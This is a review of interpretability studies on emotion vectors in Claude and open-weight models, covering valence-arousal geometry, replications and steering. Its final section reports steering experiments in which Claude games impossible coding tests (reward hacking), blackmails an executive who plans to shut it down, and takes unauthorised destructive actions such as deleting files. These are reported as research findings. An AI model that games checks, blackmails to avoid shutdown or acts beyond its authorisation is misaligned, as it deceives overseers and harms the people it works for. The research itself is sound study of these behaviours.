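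One early check measured which words each vector makes more likely. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a large matrix to score every possible next token. Multiplying an emotion vector by the same matrix shows which tokens' scores it raises. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "guilty" vector those of "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". The "desperate" stories did not contain that word, so the vector seems to have captured the concept from the situations.

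### The leading components

The researchers compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Fear and anxiety had similar vectors, while joy and sadness had a negative similarity.

In a principal component analysis of all 171 vectors, the first component explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. (Hollowell noticed that one caption in the paper gives 26% and 15%.) Once the mean is subtracted, 171 vectors can spread over at most 170 components, so an even spread would give each component about 0.6%, far less than either of the first two. But together those two explain only about 41% of the variance, so most of what distinguishes one emotion vector from another lies outside the plane of the circumplex.

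The first component runs from fear, sadness and anger to joy, contentment and excitement. The second has words such as "enthusiastic" and "outraged" at one end and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" at the other. To check whether these components correspond to valence and arousal, the researchers used norms that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. Only 45 of the study's 171 emotion words are among those terms. For these 45 words, the first component correlated with human ratings of pleasure at 0.81 and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

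Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained: the first component accounts for about 66% of the variation in the pleasure ratings, and the second for about 44% of the variation in the arousal ratings. With 45 words, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are roughly 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.46 to 0.80 for arousal. Both correlations are well above zero, but the evidence for equating the second component with arousal is clearly weaker than the evidence for equating the first with valence. The paper also reports that arousal occupies a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

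The researchers also asked Claude to rate all 171 words for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. For the same 45 words, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. Claude's arousal ratings therefore match people's much more closely than its second component does. Some of this accuracy may come from memory, since the 1977 norms or similar ones could be in its training text. But the result shows that a model can have very good information about a human dimension that does not line up closely with any one of its leading components.

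The 1977 norms also cover a third dimension, dominance, or how much in control a person feels. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test it. Hollowell lists this as an open problem and suggests the third component as a natural candidate.

The researchers also sorted the vectors into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average. They tried several numbers of groups and reported the result for ten, which Claude named. Some groups are unsurprising, such as "Hostile Anger", whose 25 members include "furious", "irritated" and "resentful". Others are odder. "Fear and Overwhelm" puts "amazed" and "awestruck" with "terrified", and "Competitive Pride" puts "proud" and "triumphant" with "spiteful" and "vengeful". Valence would split each of these two groups, so their members must share something else, perhaps being overwhelmed in the first and rivalry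 in the second.

To see whether the arrangement depends on the layer, the researchers measured the similarity between every pair of emotions at each of 14 evenly spaced layers and compared the results across layers. The pattern of similarities changed little from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

### What the set-up fixed in advance

As in the example with four invented vectors, the choice of words and stories limited what the components could show. They could only describe differences among the listed emotions. The list includes "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", so the analysis counts nearly the same emotion four times. Hollowell also quotes the original paper's warning that vectors from such stories may be biased toward "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

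But the procedure didn't fix in advance what the components would represent or in which order they would come. The largest one could have separated emotions about other people, such as jealousy and gratitude, from emotions a person can have alone, or sudden feelings from slow ones. Arousal could have come before valence, or the correlations with the 1977 ratings could have been close to zero. Any of these results would have counted against the expected structure, or at least against its usual axes. This was therefore a real test, although an easy one for a system trained on human writing, as the authors suggest when they call the match unsurprising.

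The geometry supports the claim that Claude's emotion concepts are related to one another much as people's are. It cannot show that valence is an axis of the model's representations more generally, because the analysis included only emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues write that the same method could extract many other kinds of concepts, and that they don't mean to suggest emotion concepts have a unique status or are represented more strongly than others. They chose emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm, concern or frustration but seldom express hunger or soreness.

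### Situations that never name the emotion

A vector computed from stories might still capture stock details of Claude's fiction, such as trembling hands and racing hearts. The researchers therefore wrote twelve messages like those a user might send, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years. In another, the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. For each message, they compared the activation on the last token before Claude's reply with the vectors for the twelve emotions. Each vector was generally most similar to the activation for its own scenario.

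The "loving" vector was active in all twelve scenarios. Only one user was expressing love, so the activation probably reflects the sympathetic reply Claude was about to write. The test is also small, and some messages contain strong hints about the emotion. The message about guilt, for example, includes the words "I feel terrible".

The painkiller test removes most such hints by changing only one number in the message. Anthropic reports that the "afraid" reading rose in this test and the "calm" reading fell. In a harder version, the user cheerfully writes that the painkiller has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams still increased the "terrified" reading. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two doses. The difference appeared in later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the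 message. A detector of frightened language would not have responded this way, because the message contains none.

The model handled negation in a similar way. Early layers gave nearly the same reading whether a user said they felt an emotion or said they did not. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped almost to zero.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

To find out whether the vectors also affect what Claude does, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from appealing to repugnant, and asked Claude to choose between them two at a time. They used all 4,032 ordered pairs, so each activity appeared both first and second against every other. From the choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, the rating used for chess players, based on wins and losses. Admitting uncertainty scored highest, at 2,885. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and giving instructions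 for a mass-casualty attack scored lowest, at 521.

Separately, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector was activated on the words describing it. Across the 64 activities, activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Claude therefore tended to prefer activities that activated "blissful", but these correlations alone can't show that the vector influenced its choices.

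For the causal test, the researchers split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector only while Claude processed the descriptions of one half, then ran all the choices again. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. With a 212-point gain, an activity that Claude had chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time.

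The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. For each vector, they measured how strongly its reading correlated with Claude's preferences and how much steering with it changed Elo. Across the 35 vectors, these two measures correlated at 0.85, so a vector's correlation with preference predicted the effect of steering well. The result could easily have been different, because a direction can carry information that the model doesn't use. The exact figure depends partly on which vectors the researchers picked. They included vectors with strongly positive and strongly negative correlations with preference, and such a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

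Valence explains much of the pattern. The more pleasant Claude rated an emotion, the more positively its vector was linked to Claude's preferences, with a correlation of 0.76. This is better evidence that valence matters than the principal components are, because it connects valence to behaviour. In other experiments, steering with the vectors for "desperate" and "calm", which are also on the list, changed how often Claude blackmailed someone or cheated on coding tasks.

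One reason to be careful with the preference result is that the steering was strong, at half the typical size of an activation in those layers. In an appendix example, Claude normally refuses to describe defrauding elderly people, but with "blissful" steering at 0.3, it calls the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude doesn't mention the fraud and writes vaguely about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in Elo may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the option was.

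How strongly an activity activates "blissful" is also an imperfect guide to where it ranks in the model's preferences. Admitting uncertainty was the favourite but hardly activated it, while working on something boring activated it almost six times as much and ranked well down the list.

Finally, the study compares emotion vectors only with one another. The least preferred activities are nearly all harmful, so a vector for harm, or for requests that Claude should refuse, might predict and change Claude's choices just as well. The experiment shows that emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences, but it does not establish that "emotion" is the best description of what they change.

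### Which speaker, and for how long

Unlike human moods, the vectors in Claude seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including text Claude is about to write. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may go back to tracking those of Claude's own role when the story ends.

The researchers tested this with eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with readings just before Claude's reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

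The "sad" reading does not measure Claude's mood, but none of this rules out a lasting emotional state. The paper points out that a language model can look back at earlier text, so it could retrieve the right emotion at each step without keeping it active between steps. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single emotional state that persists through a conversation.

The study also found distinctions that the circumplex doesn't contain. The researchers had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI each felt a randomly chosen emotion, then computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. For the same emotion, these two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker. It made little difference whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and the same split appeared when the researchers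 renamed the two "Person 1" and "Person 2".

Both sets of vectors nevertheless had a similar internal arrangement, with fear close to anxiety, for example. A researcher who looked only at the similarities among emotions would have found the same human-like arrangement in each set and could have missed that the model has two distinct sets. Claude represents an emotion very differently depending on whether it belongs to the current speaker, and the circumplex has no axis for that difference.

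Some of the vectors for the other speaker's emotions seem to include a reaction to those emotions. The "other speaker is angry" vector was most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". When the researchers steered Claude with it after a simple greeting, Claude apologised.

Another experiment shows that naming a vector after the data used to compute it can be misleading. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character felt one emotion while displaying another, and computed a vector for each hidden emotion. The vector from characters hiding anger would normally be named "hidden anger", but it activated most on passages in which people said things like "I am not angry". Steering with such vectors made fictional characters deny the emotion. For example, a man who owed money to a violent creditor claimed to be afraid of nothing. The researchers therefore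 renamed the vectors "emotion deflection" vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues claim that Claude has representations of emotion concepts and that these affect its behaviour, but not that Claude experiences any of these emotions. They note that the same vectors apply to the assistant, the user and fictional characters with apparently equal status, whereas a person feels emotions from one point of view.

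### Before and after assistant training

The researchers had the base model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could examine how much of this came from the later training. They gave both models the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally difficult, such as a question about how Claude feels about Anthropic retiring it, and read the emotion vectors just before each reply. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the difficult ones.

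Later training changed the readings in almost the same way for both kinds of prompt (the changes correlated at 0.90). "Brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable" rose, while "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" fell. The authors describe this as a move toward lower valence and lower arousal.

The full list of changes fits that description only partly. Pleasant words such as "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful" rose, as did high-arousal words such as "anxious", "stressed" and "tense". Many of the words that fell, including "smug", "defiant", "stubborn" and "self-confident", suggest strength or control. That seems more like a drop in dominance, the dimension from the 1977 norms that the study left out. Dominance doesn't fit perfectly either, since "embarrassed" and "humiliated" also fell, but the example shows how easily a change can be described using only the two dimensions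 available.

The base model's preferences among the 64 activities were weaker than the finished assistant's but mostly similar. The main exception was harmful and power-seeking activities, which the assistant liked much less. Steering also worked in the base model, where the correlation between a vector's link to preference and its effect on preference when steered was 0.87, about the same as in the assistant. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because Anthropic trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, and it fits the paper's interpretation that most of the mechanism comes from learning to predict human text.

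This comparison assumes that each direction kept its meaning through training, because the researchers computed the vectors on the finished assistant and used the same ones on the base model. If some directions had rotated, a lower reading on "playful" could mean that the vector was slightly misaligned with the concept. The similar results in the two models make a large rotation unlikely, but measuring it would require computing new vectors from the base model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Claude. Hollowell computed vectors directly from a base model in another family, Gemma, and found that valence held up better than arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found the same in other open models.

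## Valence and arousal in open models: one axis repeats, the other depends on the set-up

Nobody outside Anthropic can read Claude's activations, so other researchers have looked for the same emotion geometry in models with publicly downloadable weights. Hollowell's September 2026 study of the base model Gemma 2 27B stayed closest to the original. It used the same word list, story prompt, method of averaging activations and 1977 human ratings. Hollowell chose layer 31 of Gemma's 46 in advance to match the depth of Anthropic's layer.

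At that layer the results are close to Claude's. The first component explains 26.7% of the variance (about 27% in Claude) and the second explains 13.4% (about 14% in Claude). The first correlates with human valence ratings at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85), compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second correlates with arousal ratings at 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80), compared with 0.66 in Claude. The first component is almost unrelated to arousal and the second to valence, so neither axis mixes valence and arousal the way an excitement–depression axis would.

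By these figures, arousal repeated better than valence. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because each axis also had to hold up when the number of emotion words or the layer changed. Valence passed both tests, while arousal failed both. Hollowell calls the failure narrow and had set no numerical thresholds in advance, so another author might have judged it differently. Nobody has published the same test for Claude, whose arousal axis might also fail.

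### Where in the network arousal appears

Hollowell repeated the analysis at every layer and on Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The table gives average correlations with the human ratings. For layers 0 to 26, the arousal figures show only the size of the correlation, because its sign changed from layer to layer.

| Part of Gemma | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
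|---|---:|---:|
| Word embeddings | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Layers 22–26 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Layers 27–34 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Layers 35–40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Layers 41–45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Valence is visible from the earliest layers and becomes clearer in later ones. The second component does not correlate consistently with arousal until layer 27. For example, the correlation is 0.47 at layer 17 but −0.41 at layer 26.

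Part of the reason may be that the second and third components explain similar amounts of variance (13.4% and 11.6% at layer 31). When the vectors spread almost equally along two directions, a small change in the data can rotate the components a long way. If such a change adds a covariance *c* between two components with variances *λ*₂ and *λ*₃, the axes turn by an angle *θ*, where

tan 2*θ* = 2*c* / (*λ*₂ − *λ*₃)

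If two components have variances of 13.4 and 11.6, a covariance of 0.9 between them rotates their axes by 22.5 degrees. The same covariance between the first and second components would rotate their axes by less than 4 degrees, because the first component's variance is much larger. The valence axis therefore barely moves under changes that rotate the arousal axis.

Hollowell's figures for layer 26 fit this explanation. The second component has an absolute correlation of only 0.41 with arousal, but the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71. A researcher who checked only the second component would conclude that arousal is mostly missing from that layer, although much of it lies along a direction that combines the two components. At layer 31 the best combination reaches 0.75, so even there the second component does not capture all the arousal information in the two.

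### What the words alone provide

The embedding row of the table is a simple baseline. Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each story and built 171 emotion vectors from these averages in the usual way. A token's embedding is the same wherever it occurs, so "shot" has the same embedding in a story about a robbery as in one about a basketball game. The vectors therefore contain information only about which words the stories use, not about word order or context.

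Much of the geometry was present before Gemma had processed a single sentence. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. The first two components explained 23.1% and 14.5% of the variance, close to their shares at layer 31. Hollowell treats the match between Gemma's 26.7% and Claude's 27% as one of the strongest agreements between the two studies, but a similar split appears without sentence processing, and the share also depends on the layer, reaching 43% at layer 10.

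Even without emotion words, a story about a frightened character tends to contain words such as "trembled", and a story about a joyful one tends to contain words such as "laughed". Averaging the embeddings captures these differences in vocabulary, and the layers add further information. Based on the squared correlations, the embeddings account for about 23% of the variation in human valence ratings, and layer 31 accounts for about 52%. For arousal, the embeddings account for 3% and layer 31 for 45%.

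For part of valence, the baseline confirms what Sofroniew and colleagues expected of simpler programs. However, the embeddings were learned during Gemma's training, so they are not fully independent of the model. Hollowell also cites a 2016 study by Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury, who found valence but not arousal among the leading components of word vectors computed from which words occur together.

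Arousal is therefore the better evidence that the network computes something about emotion from context, even though it is the less stable axis. The contrast is a little less sharp than the table suggests. With 45 rated words, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.45, and the correlation was 0.28 without the step that removes the main directions of neutral text. Word choice may carry some information about arousal, but probably much less than layer 31 does.

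### Axes fitted to ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Lihao Sun and colleagues found an arrangement of emotions closer to Russell's circle than the one in Gemma. They studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models using GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation on neutral comments from the average on comments with that label. In Llama, the first component of the resulting vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

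They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and looked for the mixture of components that best reproduced its ratings:

arousal axis = *b*₁ × PC1 + *b*₂ × PC2 + … + *b*ₖ × PC*k*

The weights *b* come from ridge regression, which fits the ratings while penalizing large weights. In Llama, the fitted positions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a rough ring.

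When the fit is this good, a plot of the vectors on the fitted axes largely reproduces the ratings, so if Llama's ratings of the 27 words form a ring, the plotted vectors will too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the regression finds directions that agree with the ratings by construction, but add that this does not strictly guarantee a ring, because the vectors come from comments and the ratings from single words. That is true, but with so few words, regression can partly fit even random ratings. With ten components and 27 words, ordinary regression would explain on average 10/26 of the variance in random ratings, a correlation of about 0.62. The ridge penalty lowers this figure but does not remove the problem.

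The ring is also less distinct than it looks in the plot. The measure used divides the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, so a perfect ring would score infinity. Llama scored 4.08 and the two Qwen models 3.13 and 2.76. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only Llama's emotions look clearly more like a ring than a disc.

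Sun and colleagues ran a fairer test, using words that played no part in the fit. They projected 44,728 English words onto the two axes and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for only about 5% of the variation in human arousal ratings. They point out that how arousing something is depends on the situation, which a word alone doesn't convey. The result agrees with Hollowell's baseline, where word choice indicated valence much better than arousal.

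The arousal axis also depends on whose ratings the researchers use. When they replaced the model's ratings with human ones, the valence axis kept much the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.90 in every case), but the arousal axis turned by up to about 49 degrees. The fit to the human ratings improved, with a correlation of 0.95 for arousal in Llama.

Steering gives some support to the fitted arousal axis. Pushing Llama along it raised the arousal of its writing by 0.50 on a five-point scale, as scored by a separate program. Pushing toward pleasantness raised arousal almost as much, by 0.49, since very pleasant text also tends to be exciting. But pushing along the arousal axis hardly changed the valence.

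*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) has a similar difficulty. The researchers started with sparse-autoencoder features, which are learned without emotion labels, but then compressed them to three dimensions using each word's emotion label. All three dimensions correlated with both valence and arousal, so none represented either one alone.

When Hollowell fitted an arousal axis to Gemma's components, the correlation rose to 0.89, so arousal is evidently readable. But a good fit does not show that arousal is one of the model's own axes, because a researcher could fit an axis for dominance or politeness in the same way.

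### Twenty-seven words or 171

The unfitted results still seem to conflict, since Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 between arousal and the second component, while Sun and colleagues found no component that correlated with arousal above 0.54. Hollowell suspected that the length of the word list explained the difference and reran the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions from the original 171. The median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. In about two-thirds of the sets, arousal was no longer mainly on the second component.

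Hollowell also ruled out some other explanations. The correlation on the full list was still 0.62 without the neutral-text cleaning. It was 0.64 with the lexicon that Sun and colleagues used, which covers 161 of the words, but only 0.50 with a third set of human ratings.

This shows that a short list is enough to produce the weak result, but Hollowell's conclusion that list size accounts for the disagreement goes a bit further than the test. Sun and colleagues also used real comments, took the activation at the last token, and studied models trained as assistants. Their list, from GoEmotions, has no label for calm, serene, sleepy or bored, and its calmest label is probably relief. Arousal varies little across a list with few low-arousal emotions, however long the list is.

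The longer list isn't the correct one either, since nothing about a model determines how many near-synonyms for fear a list should contain. The order of the components depends partly on how many are included.

### Stories, faces and comments

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues kept the same 171 words but varied the stories. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then had both models read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

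| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's made little difference to valence, but it nearly doubled the arousal correlation in Gemma-4-E4B and more than doubled it in Apertus. Because the correlation rose in Apertus too, the change can't be explained simply by models doing best on their own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and describe more bodily signs of excitement, but they did not test this. If furious and annoyed characters behave much alike in Apertus's stories, any analysis will find little difference in arousal between them. There were also only nine stories per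 emotion, compared with Hollowell's 1,200, so chance plot details will affect these vectors more.

Their results also qualify the claim that the valence axis repeats. The correlations in the table come from the best of 31 or 40 layers, and the best layer is at a different depth in each model. In Apertus, valence was nearly absent from the first component until about halfway through the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, run on Apertus's stories, the first component's correlation with valence peaked early, fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little as the correlation fell, so the model probably kept the valence information while the first component came to reflect some other difference. A researcher who had chosen one of the final layers in advance would have reported almost no valence axis, even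 though the correlation at the best layer is 0.79.

Xing, Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to three models that take in pictures as well as text, in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (September 2026). They used seven kinds of material: stories by three writers, two collections of photographed faces, and artificial portraits and scenes. Across the 21 combinations of model and material, the median correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.58 for arousal.

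Each of these correlations is computed from only six emotions, and the researchers chose the sign of each component to agree with the human ratings. With unrelated numbers, this procedure would give a correlation above 0.58 about 23% of the time and above 0.90 less than 2% of the time. The valence result is therefore convincing even for a single combination, but a typical arousal result could easily be due to chance.

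Xing and colleagues also compared the full arrangements of the six emotions by correlating their tables of similarities. Different models given the same material produced very similar arrangements, with a median correlation of 0.95. The correlation was only 0.66 when the same model was given different material. One collection of faces accounts for much of this gap, because its vectors put disgust near happiness and fear near anger.

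In Hollowell's replication, Gemma and Claude both read stories that Claude had written from one prompt, so some of their agreement may come from the stories. Hollowell acknowledges this by describing the result as how Gemma represents emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction", and lists a test with another writer as an open experiment.

Hollowell checked the vectors on 723 documents from outside sources and found that emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens (a correlation of 0.91 across all pairs). This is weaker support than it sounds, because vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give similar readings on almost any text.

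Cleaning the vectors can also affect the result. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed a valence direction in two small Qwen2.5 models by taking the difference between the average vectors for four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions. They compared it with the direction that separates positive tweets from negative ones. Before cleaning, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.17. After cleaning, the similarities were 0.72 and 0.66.

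In these models, a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance on neutral text, and removing it revealed the agreement. The same kind of cleaning in Gemma 2 27B only raised the valence correlation from 0.68 to 0.72. Khan and colleagues did not test arousal, but their study shows that even results for valence can depend on a technical step.

### How far studies can disagree

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured both how similar models are and how much the method can hide that similarity. Jeong used the same procedure to extract vectors for 21 emotions (counting "neutral" as one) from twelve small models. Across five of the six model families, the tables of similarities among the emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between any two assistant models. Within each of these five families, the correlation between the base model and the assistant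 built from it was 0.92 or above, so further training had changed the arrangement little.

The exception was the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which correlated with every other model at only about 0.2. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences all pointed in nearly the same direction, so the differences between emotions were too small to measure reliably. The low correlation therefore reflects this measurement problem more than how the model arranges emotions.

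Jeong then kept the model fixed and changed the procedure. Both versions took activations while the model wrote emotional text, but they differed in eight details, including the number of prompts, the layer, the token and what was subtracted from the average. For each model, the two tables of similarities were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B.

This disagreement does not necessarily undermine comparisons between studies, because most of it could come from one poor choice. One version averaged fifty samples per emotion, while the other used a single sample, in which the plot would probably obscure the emotion. Jeong changed all eight details together and did not find out which mattered. The paper also describes one of the two versions inconsistently, including its numerical precision, so the exact figures are hard to interpret.

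Precision also affects the results. Storing the models' numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced agreement to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama, but Hollowell found nearly identical vectors in Gemma with 16 and 32 bits. Compressing a model to save memory may therefore change its emotion geometry, and a failure to find arousal in a compressed model would be hard to attribute to the model itself.

### A curve inside the circle

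Russell's circle allows for emotions that are both very pleasant and very calm. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a shape closer to a V. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to identify the emotion in GoEmotions comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart from the model's activations. They treated pairs that were easy to tell apart as distant, and drew a two-dimensional map from these distances. Neutral comments lay at the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other.

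People's ratings have a similar pattern, since very pleasant and very unpleasant things both tend to be arousing. The models' maps matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral, and 34 of 80 in the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

A V-shaped relationship between valence and arousal can mislead a method that fits straight axes. Suppose five emotions have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and arousals of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Valence completely determines arousal, but the correlation between them is zero. Principal component analysis would return two perpendicular components, and a researcher would report two independent dimensions, although a single bent line is enough to describe the data.

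Hollowell tested for this bend in Gemma 2 27B by correlating the second component with the strength of valence, whether positive or negative. The correlation was 0.24, so the bend explains only about 6% of the variance in the second component, which is the arousal axis there. Choi and Weber also describe the curvature as modest. A method that follows curves gave a better one-dimensional map than a straight-line method, but almost no improvement with two or more dimensions.

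They also found that the variance was spread over many dimensions. By one measure, Gemma's 20 emotions occupied about 17 of a possible 19. Some of this spread may come from using classifier accuracy as a distance. Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy, which makes most pairs look almost equally far apart, and 20 points that are all equally far apart always need 19 dimensions. Still, a map can match valence and arousal while leaving out most of what distinguishes one emotion from another.

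### The dimension nobody measured

Neither Anthropic's team nor Hollowell compared the components with dominance, the third dimension in the 1977 ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used a lexicon that also rates dominance, but they too analysed only valence and arousal. *ESC* (2026), a paper on emotion in vision-language models, concludes that including dominance complicates an experiment for little benefit, citing human studies in which it explained much less variance than the other two dimensions.

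Dominance is also hard to separate from valence. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026), the two correlate at 0.96 across the 27 GoEmotions categories. Any component that tracks valence on that list will track dominance nearly as well, so calling the first component "valence" is partly a convention. When the researchers removed the part of dominance that valence predicts, the small remainder separated anger, annoyance and disgust from fear and nervousness, a difference for which the circumplex has no axis.

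According to Hollowell, a 2025 study of open models by Reichman and colleagues found that the leading components of an emotion space qualitatively resembled valence and dominance, and that the space generalised across languages and model families. If so, dominance would take the place that arousal has in the circumplex. But a resemblance judged by which emotions lie at each end of a component is weak evidence when the candidate dimensions overlap so much.

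Dominance ratings exist for 161 of the 171 words, so a researcher could use them to test Hollowell's candidate, the third component. The test would first have to remove valence from the ratings, and also arousal, because the third component already carries some arousal. Hollowell has published the vectors, so anyone could run the test without access to the model.

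## Do emotion vectors name what drives misbehaviour?

Anthropic has suggested watching emotion vectors for signs that a model is about to misbehave. This could work even if the vectors do not form a neat circle, but only if they respond to whatever leads a model to misbehave. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which steering changed how often Claude cheated.

### Two ways to make Claude cheat

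In Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. Its hardest test allowed a ten-thousandth of a second for 100,000 numbers, about a fifth of the time Python's built-in function took. Claude could report that the test was unreasonable, or it could use a short formula that gives the total because the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced. A program that uses this formula passes the tests but can return wrong totals for other lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

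Without steering, Claude cheated on this task 30% of the time. When the researchers pushed its activations along the "desperate" vector by 5% of an activation's typical size, it cheated every time. An equal push in the opposite direction stopped the cheating. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. Across all seven tasks, going from a 10% push away from "desperate" to a 10% push toward it raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same change along "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

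Pushing Claude toward "desperate" and pushing it away from "calm" both increased cheating, but the resulting text was very different. In the example where it was pushed toward "desperate", Claude reasoned methodically, examined the tests, found the formula and presented it as an insight, with no sign of distress. In the example where it was pushed away from "calm", it interrupted itself, wrote in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

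The researchers also measured the "desperate" vector's activation during an unsteered run in which Claude cheated. Activation was low at first, rose as the tests kept failing, and fell once the shortcut passed them.

They found similar effects on blackmail. Claude works as an email assistant and learns that a company executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude chose blackmail in 22% of unsteered runs. A 5% push toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and a 5% push away from "calm" raised it to 66%. The opposite pushes reduced it to zero. The "desperate" runs did contain frantic reasoning in this test.

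Valence cannot explain the blackmail results, because steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering away from "nervous" made it more common, and Claude then seemed confident and had few moral doubts.

### Positive emotions before destructive actions

Anthropic later applied emotion vectors to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026. The *System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a study of destructive actions. These are hard-to-reverse steps that the user has not properly authorised, such as deleting files without being asked.

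The researchers cut off real coding sessions from inside the company just before the destructive step, then let the model continue with different vectors added. They used an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced.

Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or careful personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effects. The pattern also held without steering, as readings were higher for positive emotions and lower for negative ones in the steps before a destructive action than at similar moments when the model stopped to think.

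Anthropic calls the effect of positive emotions "somewhat unexpected". It suggests a parallel with people in low moods, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. A model in a similar state might stop to think and so notice the risk.

This result seems to conflict with the one from Sonnet 4.5, which cheated less when the researchers made it calmer. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are close to "calm" in meaning, yet they made Mythos Preview behave worse. The two studies used different models, which may be part of the reason. The behaviours also differ, because a model has to keep searching for a workaround to cheat on an impossible test, while a destructive command may be the quickest next step. A state that makes a model less likely to keep working on a problem could therefore reduce cheating and increase destructive commands.

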